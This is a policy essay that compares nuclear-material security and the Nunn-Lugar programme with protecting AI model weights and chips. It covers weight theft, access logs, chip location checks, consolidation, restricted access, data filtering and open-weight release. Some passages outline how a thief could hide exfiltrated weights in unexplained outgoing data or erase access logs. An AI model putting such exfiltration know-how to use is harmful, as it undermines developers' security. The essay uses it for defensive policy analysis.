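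Very few of the 4,626 incidents involved material that could be used in a nuclear bomb. The database also covers radioisotopes and contaminated material, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). By 2009 the IAEA had documented only about 18 confirmed cases of stolen or lost plutonium and HEU, according to Bunn. The larger figures are more useful for showing where thefts happen. The database records 730 thefts and attempted thefts, almost 55 percent of them during transport, and that share has risen to nearly 70 percent in the past decade. In more than 59 percent of the transport thefts, the material is still missing, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The database includes only incidents that governments noticed and chose to report.

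### Iran's uncounted uranium

Accounting for nuclear material also depends on inspectors having access to it. On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States joined on 22 June. The International Atomic Energy Agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors by the end of June.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent when the bombing started. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms. At 60 percent enrichment, the full amount would contain about 265 kilograms of U-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, has similarly warned that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs.

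News reports still give 440.9 kilograms as Iran's current stock, but the agency says it can no longer provide any information on the stockpile's size, composition or whereabouts. Iran had stored highly enriched uranium in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, and by February 2026 satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance. The images could not show what the vehicles were carrying. As the first strikes began, Iran had told the agency that it had taken "special measures" to protect its nuclear materials and would explain them in due time, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*

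Israel and the United States attacked Iran again in February 2026. Since then, inspectors have returned only to the Bushehr power station, most recently in September, and not to the 19 other nuclear facilities Iran has declared. Bushehr's operating reactor uses ordinary Russian fuel, enriched to 4.5 percent.

One of these is an enrichment plant at Isfahan that no inspector has seen. Iran declared it the day before the first strikes, and inspectors had planned to visit the next day. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe it is somewhere in the tunnels.

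That month, Iran told the agency that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites again (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

Any inspectors who get back in will have to begin with a new count. If they find less than 440.9 kilograms, they will not be able to tell from the balance alone whether the government hid the missing material, the bombs buried or scattered it, or someone stole it in the confusion.

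### Why a stolen copy leaves no gap

Material accounting fails for model weights because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place. Suppose a developer begins the month with five authorised copies of a model, makes two more and deletes one. It should have six copies, and it finds six:

(5 + 2 − 1) − 6 = 0

If a thief copied the file during the month, seven copies now exist, but the developer still finds six and the balance is still zero. Better measurement would not help, because the count has no error to reduce.

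The simplest record a developer can keep instead is a register of every authorised copy and the machine that holds it. This makes it easier to find and delete copies that staff have left on poorly protected servers. The developer can also compute a digital fingerprint, a short number derived from the file's contents, to confirm that each registered copy is complete and unaltered. But neither record would reveal a theft, because a stolen copy has the same fingerprint and would not appear in the register.

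Access logs record who opened the weights, when, and from which machine. They can expose an employee who opens a file for no good reason. However, machines load the weights of a model on public sale every time the company adds capacity or restarts a server, so a theft may look like routine work. An intruder who steals an employee's password appears in the log as that employee. An intruder with enough control over the system may be able to erase the entry, unless the company sends its logs to a separate system that the intruder can't edit. A technician who copies data directly from a machine's memory may not create an entry.

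The closest counterpart to a material balance is a comparison between the data leaving a building and the data accounted for by known requests. Computers count bytes exactly, whereas scales can be inaccurate, but it is hard to tell which bytes belong to genuine replies. The models of the large company in the previous section send out four terabytes of text a day. If the company could not explain 1 percent of its outgoing data, a thief could hide 40 gigabytes a day in that margin, as the engineer at Luch hid his theft in the normal losses, and remove a one-terabyte file in 25 days.

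The company can reduce this margin by rerunning a sample of requests and checking that the model gives the same replies. This makes it harder for a thief to disguise pieces of the weights as ordinary replies. But it cannot reveal a stolen storage drive, or distillation, which uses only replies the company meant to send.

Developers may therefore learn about a theft much as nuclear plant operators have, when the stolen goods turn up elsewhere. The leak of Meta's LLaMA model was obvious because someone posted the weights online. A theft would be much harder for the developer to notice if the thief kept the weights private.

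### Counting chips

AI chips are much easier to account for. Each is a separate object that can't be copied like a file, so chips can be counted much like sealed fuel rods. If an owner should have 10,000 chips and finds 9,990, ten are missing, and measurement error can't explain the gap. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to monitor shipments, track inventories and use chips that can report their location. They also mention checking that owners scrap obsolete chips, since a chip recorded as scrapped could still be running.

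Governments usually start by requiring a licence to export or resell advanced chips, with a registry that records the serial number and owner of each one. The registry provides the opening stock for a balance, but a smuggler can buy through a front company and send the chips on to someone else. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. Their range ran from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, which suggests that nobody was keeping a reliable count.

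Inspectors can visit a data centre to see whether the chips are still there. If they only want to catch a large diversion, they can check a sample. Suppose an owner has secretly sold 100 of 10,000 chips. An inspector who picks about 300 serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips has a 95 percent chance of choosing at least one that is missing. If the owner has sold only eight, the inspector needs to check more than 3,100 to have the same chance. An owner could also use the tricks in the IAEA's glossary by borrowing servers for the day or filling a rack with dummies, unless the inspector can confirm each chip's identity electronically.

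Location checks would let inspectors do some of this remotely. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that no other chip has. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres round trip, so the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem further away, but he can't make the signal travel faster. To fake a nearby location, he would have to extract the chip's key and use it to reply from a computer near the server. Several servers together can usually place a chip in a region or country, though not in a particular building.

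By December 2025 Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had built optional software to verify where its chips are. American export law already required a licence to send the most advanced chips to China, but a licence records only a chip's intended destination. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to close this gap. The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before export, and it obliged exporters to report signs that their chips had been diverted. The verification requirement is aimed at foreign smuggling. It would not apply to chips that a group bought and used inside the United States, and older chips already abroad might not support verification.

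A location check also cannot find a chip that its owner has disconnected. The registry would show only that the chip had stopped replying, which could equally mean it had broken. Periodic authorisation would deal with this by making each chip stop working unless it regularly received a new digital permit, perhaps every month. None of the other measures would disable a chip after its owner had lost it.

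The objection is that whoever issued the permits could also switch off a customer's chips, and so could a hacker who broke into the system. Foreign hospitals and banks would have good reason to buy their chips elsewhere. In August 2025 Nvidia publicly rejected kill switches, arguing that they would help hackers. The security risk is real, though Nvidia also has a commercial interest in avoiding such rules.

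The accuracy a chip registry needs depends on what the missing chips could do. Suppose a registry covers a million chips and can locate 99 percent of them. The other 10,000 would be about enough to meet Barnett's lowest estimate of the number needed to train a frontier model, though a government has a fair chance of noticing a cluster that large. A group that already has a stolen model might need only eight chips to run it. The registry would have to account for more than 99.999 percent of the million chips to leave fewer than eight missing. Even then, the group could rent what it needed or buy gaming chips that the registry did not cover.

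## Reducing how much exists and where it is held

Guards and accountants have to keep working for as long as a site holds something worth stealing, so Bunn and Harrell (2012), in *Consolidation*, prefer to remove all the material. Better security can lower the chance of a theft, but only removal can bring it to zero. Once the material is gone, the site no longer needs guards or alarms, and it no longer matters whether the government stays stable.

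They also argue that the number of sites matters more than the tonnage. Terrorists need only enough material for one bomb and will take it from wherever that is easiest, so a store with 100 tonnes of plutonium is not much more dangerous than a store with one tonne. Each extra site adds another group of insiders and another chance that security is poor. By this reasoning, removing the last 50 kilograms from a university reactor can reduce the risk of theft more than removing 50 tonnes from a military store that keeps another 50.

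### Flying uranium out of Kazakhstan

When the Soviet Union collapsed, about 600 kilograms of weapons-grade HEU from an old submarine project was stored at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in eastern Kazakhstan. *Global Cleanout* (Bleek, 2004) describes an earth-floored building with padlocked doors and a loading dock for trains just behind it. Iranian nuclear experts had reportedly visited the plant by 1992. In 1993, American diplomat Andrew Weber's car mechanic told him about the uranium, apparently with the approval of senior Kazakh officials.

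American officials considered four options for the uranium in Kazakhstan. They quickly rejected doing nothing. Better locks and alarms would have helped in the short run, but the country might become unstable, and somebody would have to maintain the equipment indefinitely. Moving the uranium elsewhere in Kazakhstan had much the same drawbacks. The fourth option was to take it out of the country. Russia didn't want it, and the Americans doubted that Russia could protect it, so it went to Tennessee.

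The two governments then had to agree on a price. The State Department at first refused to pay more than market value, and the head of Kazakhstan's atomic agency replied, "What market are you talking about?" The Americans offered $16,000 per kilogram and the Kazakhs asked for about $25,000. With aid included, Kazakhstan received $30 million to $40 million, much of it for projects that the United States had wanted to support anyway.

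The operation, Project Sapphire, took place in autumn 1994. A team of 31 Americans spent about a month packing the uranium into 448 containers, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2014). Air Force planes refuelled in flight on the way home to avoid landing in another country with the uranium on board.

Sapphire removed an amount of HEU equal to about 0.05% of Russia's stock, but it emptied one of the worst-protected stores known at the time. It took more than a year from the first tip to the flight, and similar operations didn't immediately follow. Defense Secretary William Perry announced that no more were planned, although the US government knew of other HEU in Kazakhstan, most of which was still there ten years later.

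### Diluting 500 tonnes

The largest reduction came from a commercial deal in February 1993, when the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of HEU from Russian warheads after Russian plants had diluted it into fuel for American power stations. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *A Transparent Success* (2013) equates the 500 tonnes to about 20,000 warheads and reports that the fuel supplied a tenth of American electricity. The last shipment left for the enrichment company's Kentucky plant in December 2013. Occupational Health & Safety's *Final Shipment Completes Megatons to Megawatts Program* (2013) describes the deal as an $8 billion programme, which works out to $16,000 per kilogram of HEU, the same price as the first American offer to Kazakhstan.

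Diluting HEU means mixing it with uranium that contains much less U-235. The 500 tonnes became 15,259 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, or LEU, according to World Nuclear News' *Russia completes Megatons to Megawatts work*, so each kilogram of HEU became about 30.5 kilograms of fuel. If the HEU was 90 percent U-235 and the uranium added to it was 1.5 percent, the share of U-235 in the mixture was

(1 × 0.90 + 29.5 × 0.015) / 30.5 = 0.044

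or 4.4 percent, which suits an ordinary power reactor and is useless in a bomb. Anyone who wanted the HEU back would have to enrich the whole mixture again, which Bunn considers beyond any plausible terrorist group. A government with centrifuges could do it, so dilution protects much better against terrorists than against states.

The purchase probably did less to prevent theft than its size suggests. Russia still had hundreds of tonnes of HEU, spread across more buildings than any other country's. Bunn and Harrell also point out that the work involved shipping material back and forth inside Russia several times, and that uranium is most exposed to armed attack while it is being moved. Dilution meant processing HEU in bulk, and nearly all known thefts were of bulk material such as powder. But the deal put billions of dollars into a nuclear industry that had been struggling to pay its workers,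 and the uranium that reached America as fuel no longer had to be guarded.

### Getting exported fuel back

The superpowers had supplied much of the HEU at poorly guarded civilian sites. In the 1950s, the US Atoms for Peace programme began supplying research reactors to countries that promised not to build nuclear weapons. These small reactors produce neutrons for experiments and for making medical isotopes. The first exports used uranium enriched to 20 percent, but from 1958 the United States also sent HEU, mainly because the reactors performed better with it, according to the National Academies' *Reducing the Use of Highly Enriched Uranium in Civilian Research Reactors* (2016). The Soviet Union exported uranium enriched to as much as 80 percent.

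At first the United States only leased the fuel and required customers to return it after use. In 1964 it began to sell HEU without that condition (DOE Office of Inspector General, *Recovery of Highly Enriched Uranium Provided to Foreign Countries* (2004)). By 1993, 51 countries held more than 17,500 kilograms of American HEU (Government Executive, *Energy Department restructures efforts to recover foreign uranium* (2004)). Used fuel was still dangerous because its uranium remained highly enriched. A research reactor typically splits about half of the U-235 in its fuel, so out of every 100 atoms in 90 percent HEU, 45 atoms of U-235 remain beside 10 of U-238, which makes the used uranium 82 percent enriched (45/55).

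A programme to take the fuel back began in 1996 but covered only about 5,000 kilograms. Eight years later it had recovered 914 kilograms, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2004), a report by congressional auditors. Returning the fuel was voluntary, and operators in rich countries had to pay up to $4,500 per kilogram to do so. Some operators preferred to keep using their fuel. Informal approaches to Iran and Pakistan failed.

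A reactor that stops using HEU must switch to another fuel or close. Since 1978 an American programme has helped operators convert to LEU, with a target enrichment just below 20 percent. Lower enrichment is not always safer, because fuel with more U-238 produces more plutonium. The National Academies compare two versions of a 40-megawatt reactor. One uses natural uranium and makes about 8 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for a bomb. The other makes less than 100 grams but needs 30 kilograms of fresh weapons-grade HEU every year. At around 20 percent enrichment, neither the uranium nor the plutonium is very attractive to a bomb-maker.

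By late 2011 some 62 reactors had converted and about 125 had shut down without converting, so more of the progress came from closing unneeded reactors than from converting reactors to new fuel. The remaining reactors are harder to deal with. In 2005 the American government planned to deal with 105 reactors by 2014, but by 2014 it was planning for 200 by 2035. Many of those left have unusual designs and need a new kind of LEU fuel that regulators have yet to approve, according to *Qualification of New LEU Fuels for Research Reactors* by NNSA, the American agency that runs the conversion programme. Operators may also have little reason to cooperate, since some reactors already contain all the fuel they will ever need.

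According to NTI's *Minimizing Weapons-Usable Nuclear Material* (2026), 25 countries have given up all their highly enriched uranium (HEU) and separated plutonium in the past two decades. The major producers of the most widely used medical isotope once used 40 to 50 kilograms of HEU a year and now use none. Ukraine gave up its HEU more than a decade ago. Otherwise, Russian and Ukrainian troops might now be fighting around buildings that contain it.

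Weapons-usable material remains in 24 countries. Venezuela was the latest country to clear its stock. In 2026, an international team removed 13.5 kilograms from a reactor there that had been shut since the early 1990s (Nuclear News' *NNSA removes HEU from legacy Venezuelan research reactor* (2026)). NTI notes that Venezuela was not publicly known to have any.

### Fewer copies in fewer places

An AI developer can delete copies of its weights to reduce the number of places that hold them. As with plutonium, the number of sites matters more than the amount at each. A thief needs only one copy, so a data centre with a thousand copies is hardly more dangerous than one with ten.

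Suppose a company runs a model at 40 sites, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of losing the weights. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is

1 − 0.99^40 = 0.33

or 33 percent. With four sites it is about 4 percent. If the company spends some of the savings on better guards and halves the risk at each remaining site, it is 2 percent. These numbers are invented, and they flatter consolidation a little, because a hacker with an administrator's password might reach all the sites at once. Closing 36 of them would do little against that hacker, though it would help a great deal against bribed technicians.

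A company with customers all over the world has reasons to run its models in many places, but distance is a weak one. A signal in optical fibre takes about 80 milliseconds to reach a data centre 8,000 kilometres away and return, while a model often takes several seconds to write its answer. The shortage of chips and electricity is a stronger reason. Few places can supply enough of both for a popular model, so companies rent capacity wherever they find it. Some customers also require their data to stay in their own country.

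Governments could encourage some consolidation. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) suggest that Washington press American developers and cloud companies to build most of their computing capacity in the United States and closely allied countries. They are mainly worried about a shortage of chips in a crisis, but the same policy would keep more of the weights in buildings that these governments can inspect.

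A company can most easily consolidate a model's weights at a few sites when the model has few users. Four well-guarded sites might serve a few hundred organisations, but they could not serve a billion people. Limiting who may use a dangerous model also makes its weights easier to protect.

### Access for vetted users

Anthropic took this approach with Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. It announced the model in April 2026 and first offered it to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the security company Palo Alto Networks used it to find and fix flaws in their own products. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think such defenders may have needed only a few weeks' head start.

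Letting customers query a model while the developer keeps the weights is closer to America's early leases of uranium than to its later sales, because the developer can end access at any time. In June 2026 the Trump administration banned access to Mythos worldwide, then lifted the ban at the end of the month. The ban took effect without anyone having to recover files. By contrast, the fuel that America sold after 1964 took decades to retrieve, and some was never recovered.

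Restricting access to a model does not always work. The contractors who obtained a key to Mythos Preview in April 2026 came in through a data-collection platform, not one of the companies chosen to test the model. Anthropic could shut them out because they never had the weights, but it could not take back any answers they had already received. Each organisation that joins a restricted-access scheme adds employees and passwords, much as each extra reactor added people with keys.

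Staged access also works only if defenders can use the extra time. A software company can often fix a flaw in days and send customers the fix over the internet. Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that developing vaccines and stockpiling protective equipment take much longer. A model that could help someone design a pathogen might have to stay restricted for years, and rivals are unlikely to wait that long.

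### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can also try to make the model itself less dangerous. The usual method is to train it to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can undo this with a little further training. A more thorough method is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and, in principle, has no hidden knowledge to recover.

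Filtering may still achieve less than it seems to when models are improving quickly. Suppose a new model would score a hypothetical 90 percent on a hacking test without filtering and 80 percent with it. The filtered model fails twice as many tasks, 20 percent instead of 10. But if the previous model scored 30 percent, filtering removes only 10 of the 60 points the new model would have gained.

Hacking is probably hard to filter out. Leicht and Phillips-Robins observe that the skill emerges when developers train models as software engineers, because someone who understands how a program works can often see how to break it. A company that removed everything useful to a hacker would also remove much of what makes the model good at programming, which many customers pay for. Filtering may work better for specialised knowledge that most customers never need, such as how to grow a particular virus.

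Filtering resembles diluting HEU in that both leave a useful product and force an attacker to repeat some of the work, but undoing filtering can take far less work than re-enriching uranium, which requires a plant full of centrifuges. Suppose a developer used 10,000 chips for 100 days to train a model, and filtering had removed a thousandth of the data. Training the finished model on the missing part would take roughly a thousandth of the computation, or 100 chips for ten days, which a group could rent. The group would first have to collect the missing material, but much of the writing about hacking is public.

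If a government enriched one kilogram of the diluted Russian uranium back to weapons grade, the rest would still be reactor fuel. But once one person restores a model's missing skill, he can publish the new weights, and nobody else has to repeat the work. Filtering an open-weight model therefore has to withstand the most capable person who wants to undo it and would share the result. Filtering offers more protection when the developer keeps the weights, because customers then have no file to retrain.

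### Giving the weights away

A developer that publishes its weights deliberately releases what guards and locks are meant to protect. The nearest nuclear precedent is the export of HEU for research, which also served good purposes and created risks that the exporters did not take seriously until later. Those exports went to known buildings in a few dozen countries, and an American team could eventually collect the fuel, whereas anyone with an internet connection can download published weights and no one can recall them.

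Open-weight models arrive soon after the best closed models. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that they were 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task. Epoch AI expected the gap to close quickly. In the next releases, DeepSeek's models came close to the leaders, but Meta's Llama 4 disappointed. Since January 2026, Epoch AI has measured an average gap of about four months, which suggests that the gap did narrow. Neither figure covers models that companies keep for internal use.

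If open-weight models also took four months to match the hacking skills Mythos had in April, defenders with early access would have had until about August to repair their software before anyone could download an equivalent model. That head start would be useful to a company like Mozilla, but it might not help a small hospital that updates its computers once a year at all.

There is nonetheless a serious case for publishing weights. Özcan and colleagues note that open models make research possible and that many people use them. In mid-2025 Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, offered more than 200,000 models that generate text. Growing numbers of programmers from Asia, Africa and Latin America were joining AI projects, perhaps because they could build on such models without paying an American company. The economic benefits are harder to measure. Özcan and colleagues cite one study's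 projection that open-source software will add about 2.2 percent to national economies in the long run, but it covers ordinary software, and they found few studies of open-weight models themselves.

Independence may be the best argument for open models. The ban on Mythos showed foreign customers that a decision in Washington could cut them off from a model overnight. A hospital or government that runs an open model on its own computers avoids that danger and doesn't have to send confidential records to an outside company. Researchers can also examine an open model directly instead of relying on whatever access the developer allows.

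Özcan and colleagues had also seen no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models when they wrote in July 2025. They warn against taking comfort from this, because the models were improving quickly and the first clear evidence of danger might come after an irreversible release. Licences offer little protection. Meta prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

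Özcan and colleagues want developers to decide how openly to release each model according to its tested risks. A weak model could be free to download, while a more dangerous one might go only to approved researchers until there was good evidence that others could use it safely. This graded protection, which nuclear regulators already use, would leave most open models unrestricted. Testers would have to assume that users will remove every safeguard. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think such a test might be almost impossible for a strong model to pass. They want the government to develop testing methods now, because otherwise officials frightened by a new model may ban open releases.

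Such a system would work only if nearly every leading developer took part. When Kazakhstan gave up its uranium at Ulba, terrorists had one fewer place to steal from, whatever other countries did. But if nine developers withhold a dangerous model and a tenth publishes one just as capable, the nine have only delayed public access to that capability. Several developers of open-weight models are Chinese, so American rules alone could not prevent such a release.

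## Helping other holders secure what they have

Uranium stolen from a poorly secured site abroad can harm even a country that guards its own perfectly. In the 1990s, most of the worst-secured sites were in the former Soviet Union, where the United States could neither post guards nor order repairs. It offered to pay for better security instead, and Russia accepted for about twenty years.

### Paying for a former enemy's locks

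Senator Sam Nunn's interest in the problem began in the mid-1970s when, by his account in *Sen. Sam Nunn* (Budjeryn, 2017), officers at NATO bases confided to him that drugs, alcohol and low morale were spreading among the American troops who guarded nuclear weapons. He blamed this on the defeat in Vietnam and expected the loss of an empire to be much harder on Soviet troops. In August 1991, just after a failed coup in Moscow, he asked Mikhail Gorbachev whether he had kept control of the nuclear arsenal while the plotters held him captive, and Gorbachev did not answer.

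Nunn and Representative Les Aspin first proposed a bill that combined nuclear security with humanitarian aid, but they withdrew it when it became clear that voters opposed sending money to the Soviet Union. Opponents asked why American taxpayers should support an enemy. Nunn then joined with Richard Lugar, a Republican, and argued that the money would buy security for Americans. The Senate passed their version by 86 votes to 8.

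Some critics made the better argument that American aid would free Russia's own money for new nuclear weapons, a fear in Congress that Joshi and Kassenova describe in *Cooperative Threat Reduction and Pakistan*. It would have done so if Russia had been going to pay for the work anyway, but in the early 1990s Russia could not afford to, so most of the American money bought protection that nobody else would have bought. The objection became stronger as Russia recovered. *Brief Commentary on the Termination of the Nunn-Lugar Program* (Dvorkin, 2015) reports that funding fell in 2002 after Republicans argued that Russia could pay for its own disarmament, then rose again because of concern about terrorism. The Cato Institute complained that an emergency measure had turned into a Pentagon bureaucracy that achieved relatively little.

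The two governments settled the legal terms in June 1992 with an "umbrella agreement" that covered every project the Pentagon would run in Russia. It exempted the aid from Russian taxes, let Americans check how the money was used, and protected them from lawsuits. Koch, a former American official, writes in *Cooperative Threat Reduction Negotiations* that the talks took less than six months partly because the new Russian state had hardly any laws on such matters, and partly because both presidents wanted something to sign at their first summit.

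The Pentagon had less success with nuclear material. It signed an agreement with Russia's atomic energy ministry in 1993, but little happened until the following spring, when the US Energy Department gave its own laboratories money to work directly with Russian ones. *Nuclear Materials*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, describes how the weapons laboratory at Sarov built a model security system and showed it to managers from across the Russian nuclear industry in 1995. The minister, Viktor Mikhailov, liked it so much that he had the display moved to his headquarters in Moscow.

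A Russian demonstration was probably more persuasive than an American one, because it showed plant managers that they could protect their material without handing the job to foreigners. The scientists needed little convincing about the danger. Siegfried Hecker, who then ran the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, recalls in CISAC's *Cooperation of U.S., Russian Scientists Helped Avoid Nuclear Catastrophe* that Russian experts were already worried when he met them in Moscow in 1992.

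Spending grew as the work spread. Koch's figures show that the Pentagon's programme allotted Russia about $145 million a year in fiscal years 1992 to 1994 and about $289 million a year in 1997 to 1999. Dvorkin puts the total for Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus at $8.79 billion between 1991 and 2012. The Energy Department spent roughly $4 billion on Russian nuclear material over twenty years. If Dvorkin's figure covers only the Pentagon's programme, as seems likely, the Pentagon and the Energy Department together spent nearly $13 billion.

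If a terrorist bomb would cause $4 trillion in damage, as Bunn estimates, spending the $13 billion was worthwhile if it lowered the chance of one attack by about a third of a percentage point (13 / 4,000 = 0.3 percent). Much of the money went toward destroying missiles and submarines, which had separate benefits.

### Access, liability and upkeep

American officials wanted to check that the equipment they had paid for was in place and working, but the buildings they needed to visit were among the most secret in Russia. Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, writes that Russians were generally very satisfied with the help, though some senior officials called the Americans' access "unacceptable and even humiliating". He has little sympathy for this complaint, noting that an arms treaty already let each country monitor the other's missile production and that apparently no American felt humiliated.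 But those inspections were reciprocal, whereas under Nunn-Lugar Americans inspected Russian sites because Russia had accepted their money.

Liability caused even more trouble. Under the 1992 agreement, the American government and its contractors would almost never have had to pay for an accident, even if a contractor's crane dropped a container of plutonium. By 1999, when the agreement was about to expire, this protection conflicted with Russian law, and some Russian officials thought their predecessors had signed a bad deal. Washington refused to accept weaker protection, partly because it expected Congress to cut the programme if it did.

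With a month left, the Pentagon warned its contractors that all work in Russia would stop on 17 June unless the two sides had signed an extension. The Russian negotiators solved the problem by proposing to apply the extension provisionally, before their parliament ratified it, so that the old terms could continue without an immediate conflict with Russian law.

Koch thinks the breadth of the agreement helped save it. Several Russian ministries had projects under it and would have lost them all if it had ended, so they worked together to overcome resistance elsewhere in the government. Talks on disposing of plutonium, which concerned only one project, stayed deadlocked for years. Involving so many ministries also caused problems. Dvorkin contrasts Russia with Ukraine, where one deputy defence minister controlled access, customs and contracts, and the work went almost perfectly. Russia tried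 to copy this arrangement, but no ministry would give up its source of funds.

Alarms and cameras also need repairs long after their installers leave. The equipment may stop working if the donor leaves early, but the recipient has little reason to budget for upkeep if the donor stays for decades. Nunn thinks the United States remained the dominant partner for too long and should have noticed sooner that Russia resented being "the supplicant". Horner and Collina's *Nunn-Lugar Program Scaled Back* reports that by 2013 one Republican congressional aide had no confidence that Russia would match American standards once it took over, but saw no alternative.

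### Pakistan's red lines

Pakistan accepted help on much narrower terms. American officials had worried about its nuclear weapons since 2001, when some Pakistani nuclear scientists reportedly met al-Qaida's leaders. Over the next six years the Bush administration spent almost $100 million on a secret programme to help guard them, according to Physics Today's *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (2007), a summary of a New York Times story. The money paid for helicopters, night-vision goggles, radiation detectors, staff training and a training centre, still unfinished in late 2007.

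Washington wanted to know how Pakistan was using the equipment. Joshi and Kassenova explain that Pakistan refused to say because the answer might have revealed where it kept its warheads and how much fissile material it could make. The fear was reasonable because American commentators were openly discussing plans to seize the warheads in a crisis. A country in that position risks revealing targets when it lists the sites that need better locks. When the newspaper revealed the programme, the Foreign Office called the account distorted and insisted that its "red lines" had always been clear (Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007)).

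The United States kept secrets too. It considered giving Pakistan permissive action links, electronic locks that stop a warhead from detonating without the right code, but decided against it, as Arms Control Wonk's *No PALs For Paks* (2007) recounts. The technology could have revealed sensitive details of American weapons. Some Pakistanis would not have trusted the locks anyway, because they suspected they might contain a hidden switch that let Washington disable their arsenal.

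Training and advice could still improve security without anyone visiting a secret site. But the Americans could not check the results, so they had no good way to know how much their $100 million had improved security. Joshi and Kassenova suggest that Pakistan might have accepted more help through international programmes, or from China, which it trusted more.

### How Russia ended the work

In October 2012 Russia rejected an American proposal to renew the umbrella agreement, saying it was "not consistent with our ideas" about future cooperation, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Russian newspapers reported that Russia no longer needed the money and did not want to risk exposing its secrets. A narrower agreement in June 2013 left out the Russian defence ministry and changed the rules on accidents so that Russia could go to court if the two sides could not settle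 a claim within 90 days.

U.S.-Russian relations collapsed in 2014 over Russia's seizure of Crimea and the war in eastern Ukraine. That December, Russian officials told an American delegation in Moscow that they were ending most of the remaining work with Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation. *Most U.S.-Russian Nuclear Work Ends* (Reif, 2015) reports that American-funded upgrades at eight Rosatom sites with weapons-usable material would remain unfinished, although an Energy Department spokesman said Russia would fund the planned work. The United States also stopped paying for radiation detectors at Russian ports and border crossings.

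Both governments contributed to this. In the same month, Congress withheld the $92.3 million the Energy Department had requested for nuclear security in Russia. Rosatom blamed the Americans, who had already suspended cooperation on nuclear energy and science as part of their sanctions (Belfer Center's *Russia puts positive spin on nuclear security cooperation*). Bunn told PRI (2015) that Russian leaders could no longer present their country as weak and in need of American help.

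Some joint work continued, including the return of Russian-made highly enriched uranium from other countries. That work may have survived because it did not require Russia to open its sites or admit that it needed help.

Commenting on the end of the cooperation, Graham Allison recalled Dick Cheney's 1991 remark that even if the Soviets kept control of 99 percent of their nuclear weapons, as many as 250 could go missing. More than two decades later, nobody had found one outside Russian control. American money was only part of the reason, because Soviet officers brought the short-range warheads home themselves, and Nunn praises the many Russians who could have stolen weapons or material and chose not to. William Tobey warned in his own comment that much of the programme's work was at risk of deteriorating.

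### Why Russia said yes

The programme was possible because Russia was short of money, feared theft as much as the United States did, and could keep the material that the Americans were helping it protect. Dvorkin adds that even the missiles Russia destroyed under the programme were near the end of their service lives, so Russia lost little military strength by accepting help.

Pakistan's experience suggests that the last condition also depends on trust. Pakistan wanted to keep its weapons, but many Pakistanis believed that the Americans who offered to guard them would have preferred to take them away. Russia had similar suspicions, which weakened during years of practical work and returned when relations soured.

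| Condition | Russia in the 1990s | Pakistan after 2001 | China in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs the donor's money | Yes | Partly | No |
| Fears terrorists and criminals | Yes | Yes, but trusted its own controls | Yes, at least where they misuse AI |
| Wants to keep what it would be guarding | Yes | Yes | Yes for chips, but several developers publish their weights |
| Trusts the donor to leave it alone | Largely, at first | No | No |

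### Asking China to guard its chips

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the United States could urge China to safeguard its AI chips, much as it helped Russia to safeguard its uranium. China can easily pay for this itself if it sees the danger. But the United States also gained access by paying for the work in Russia, and it has no equally obvious way to persuade China to let foreigners check its safeguards.

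A shared register of chips would be especially awkward for China, because Washington could use it to see which smuggled chips had reached the country and who was using them. China has much the same reason to withhold this information as Pakistan had to hide its warheads.

Beijing could keep such a register to itself. The United States would then have to trust that it existed, but China would still have its own reason to stop criminals from buying or renting chips to attack Chinese banks and power stations. This is a more modest goal than a Nunn-Lugar programme for AI and does not require American inspectors.

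The comparison with Russia fails sooner for weights. Russian managers wanted their uranium to stay in its vault, whereas a company that publishes a model wants as many people as possible to download it. Better security would therefore be pointless, and Washington would have to ask Chinese developers to stop publishing their most dangerous models. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Beijing is courting other countries with open-source AI, so agreeing to stop could reduce China's influence.

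The dispute over distillation makes practical help harder. If an American developer explained how it recognises suspicious accounts, that might help a Chinese company catch terrorists, but it could also help the company disguise its own requests to American models. Details of server security are just as sensitive, because someone who knows exactly how a system detects intruders has a better chance of getting past it. Installing steel doors in Russian nuclear storerooms carried no such risk for American ones.

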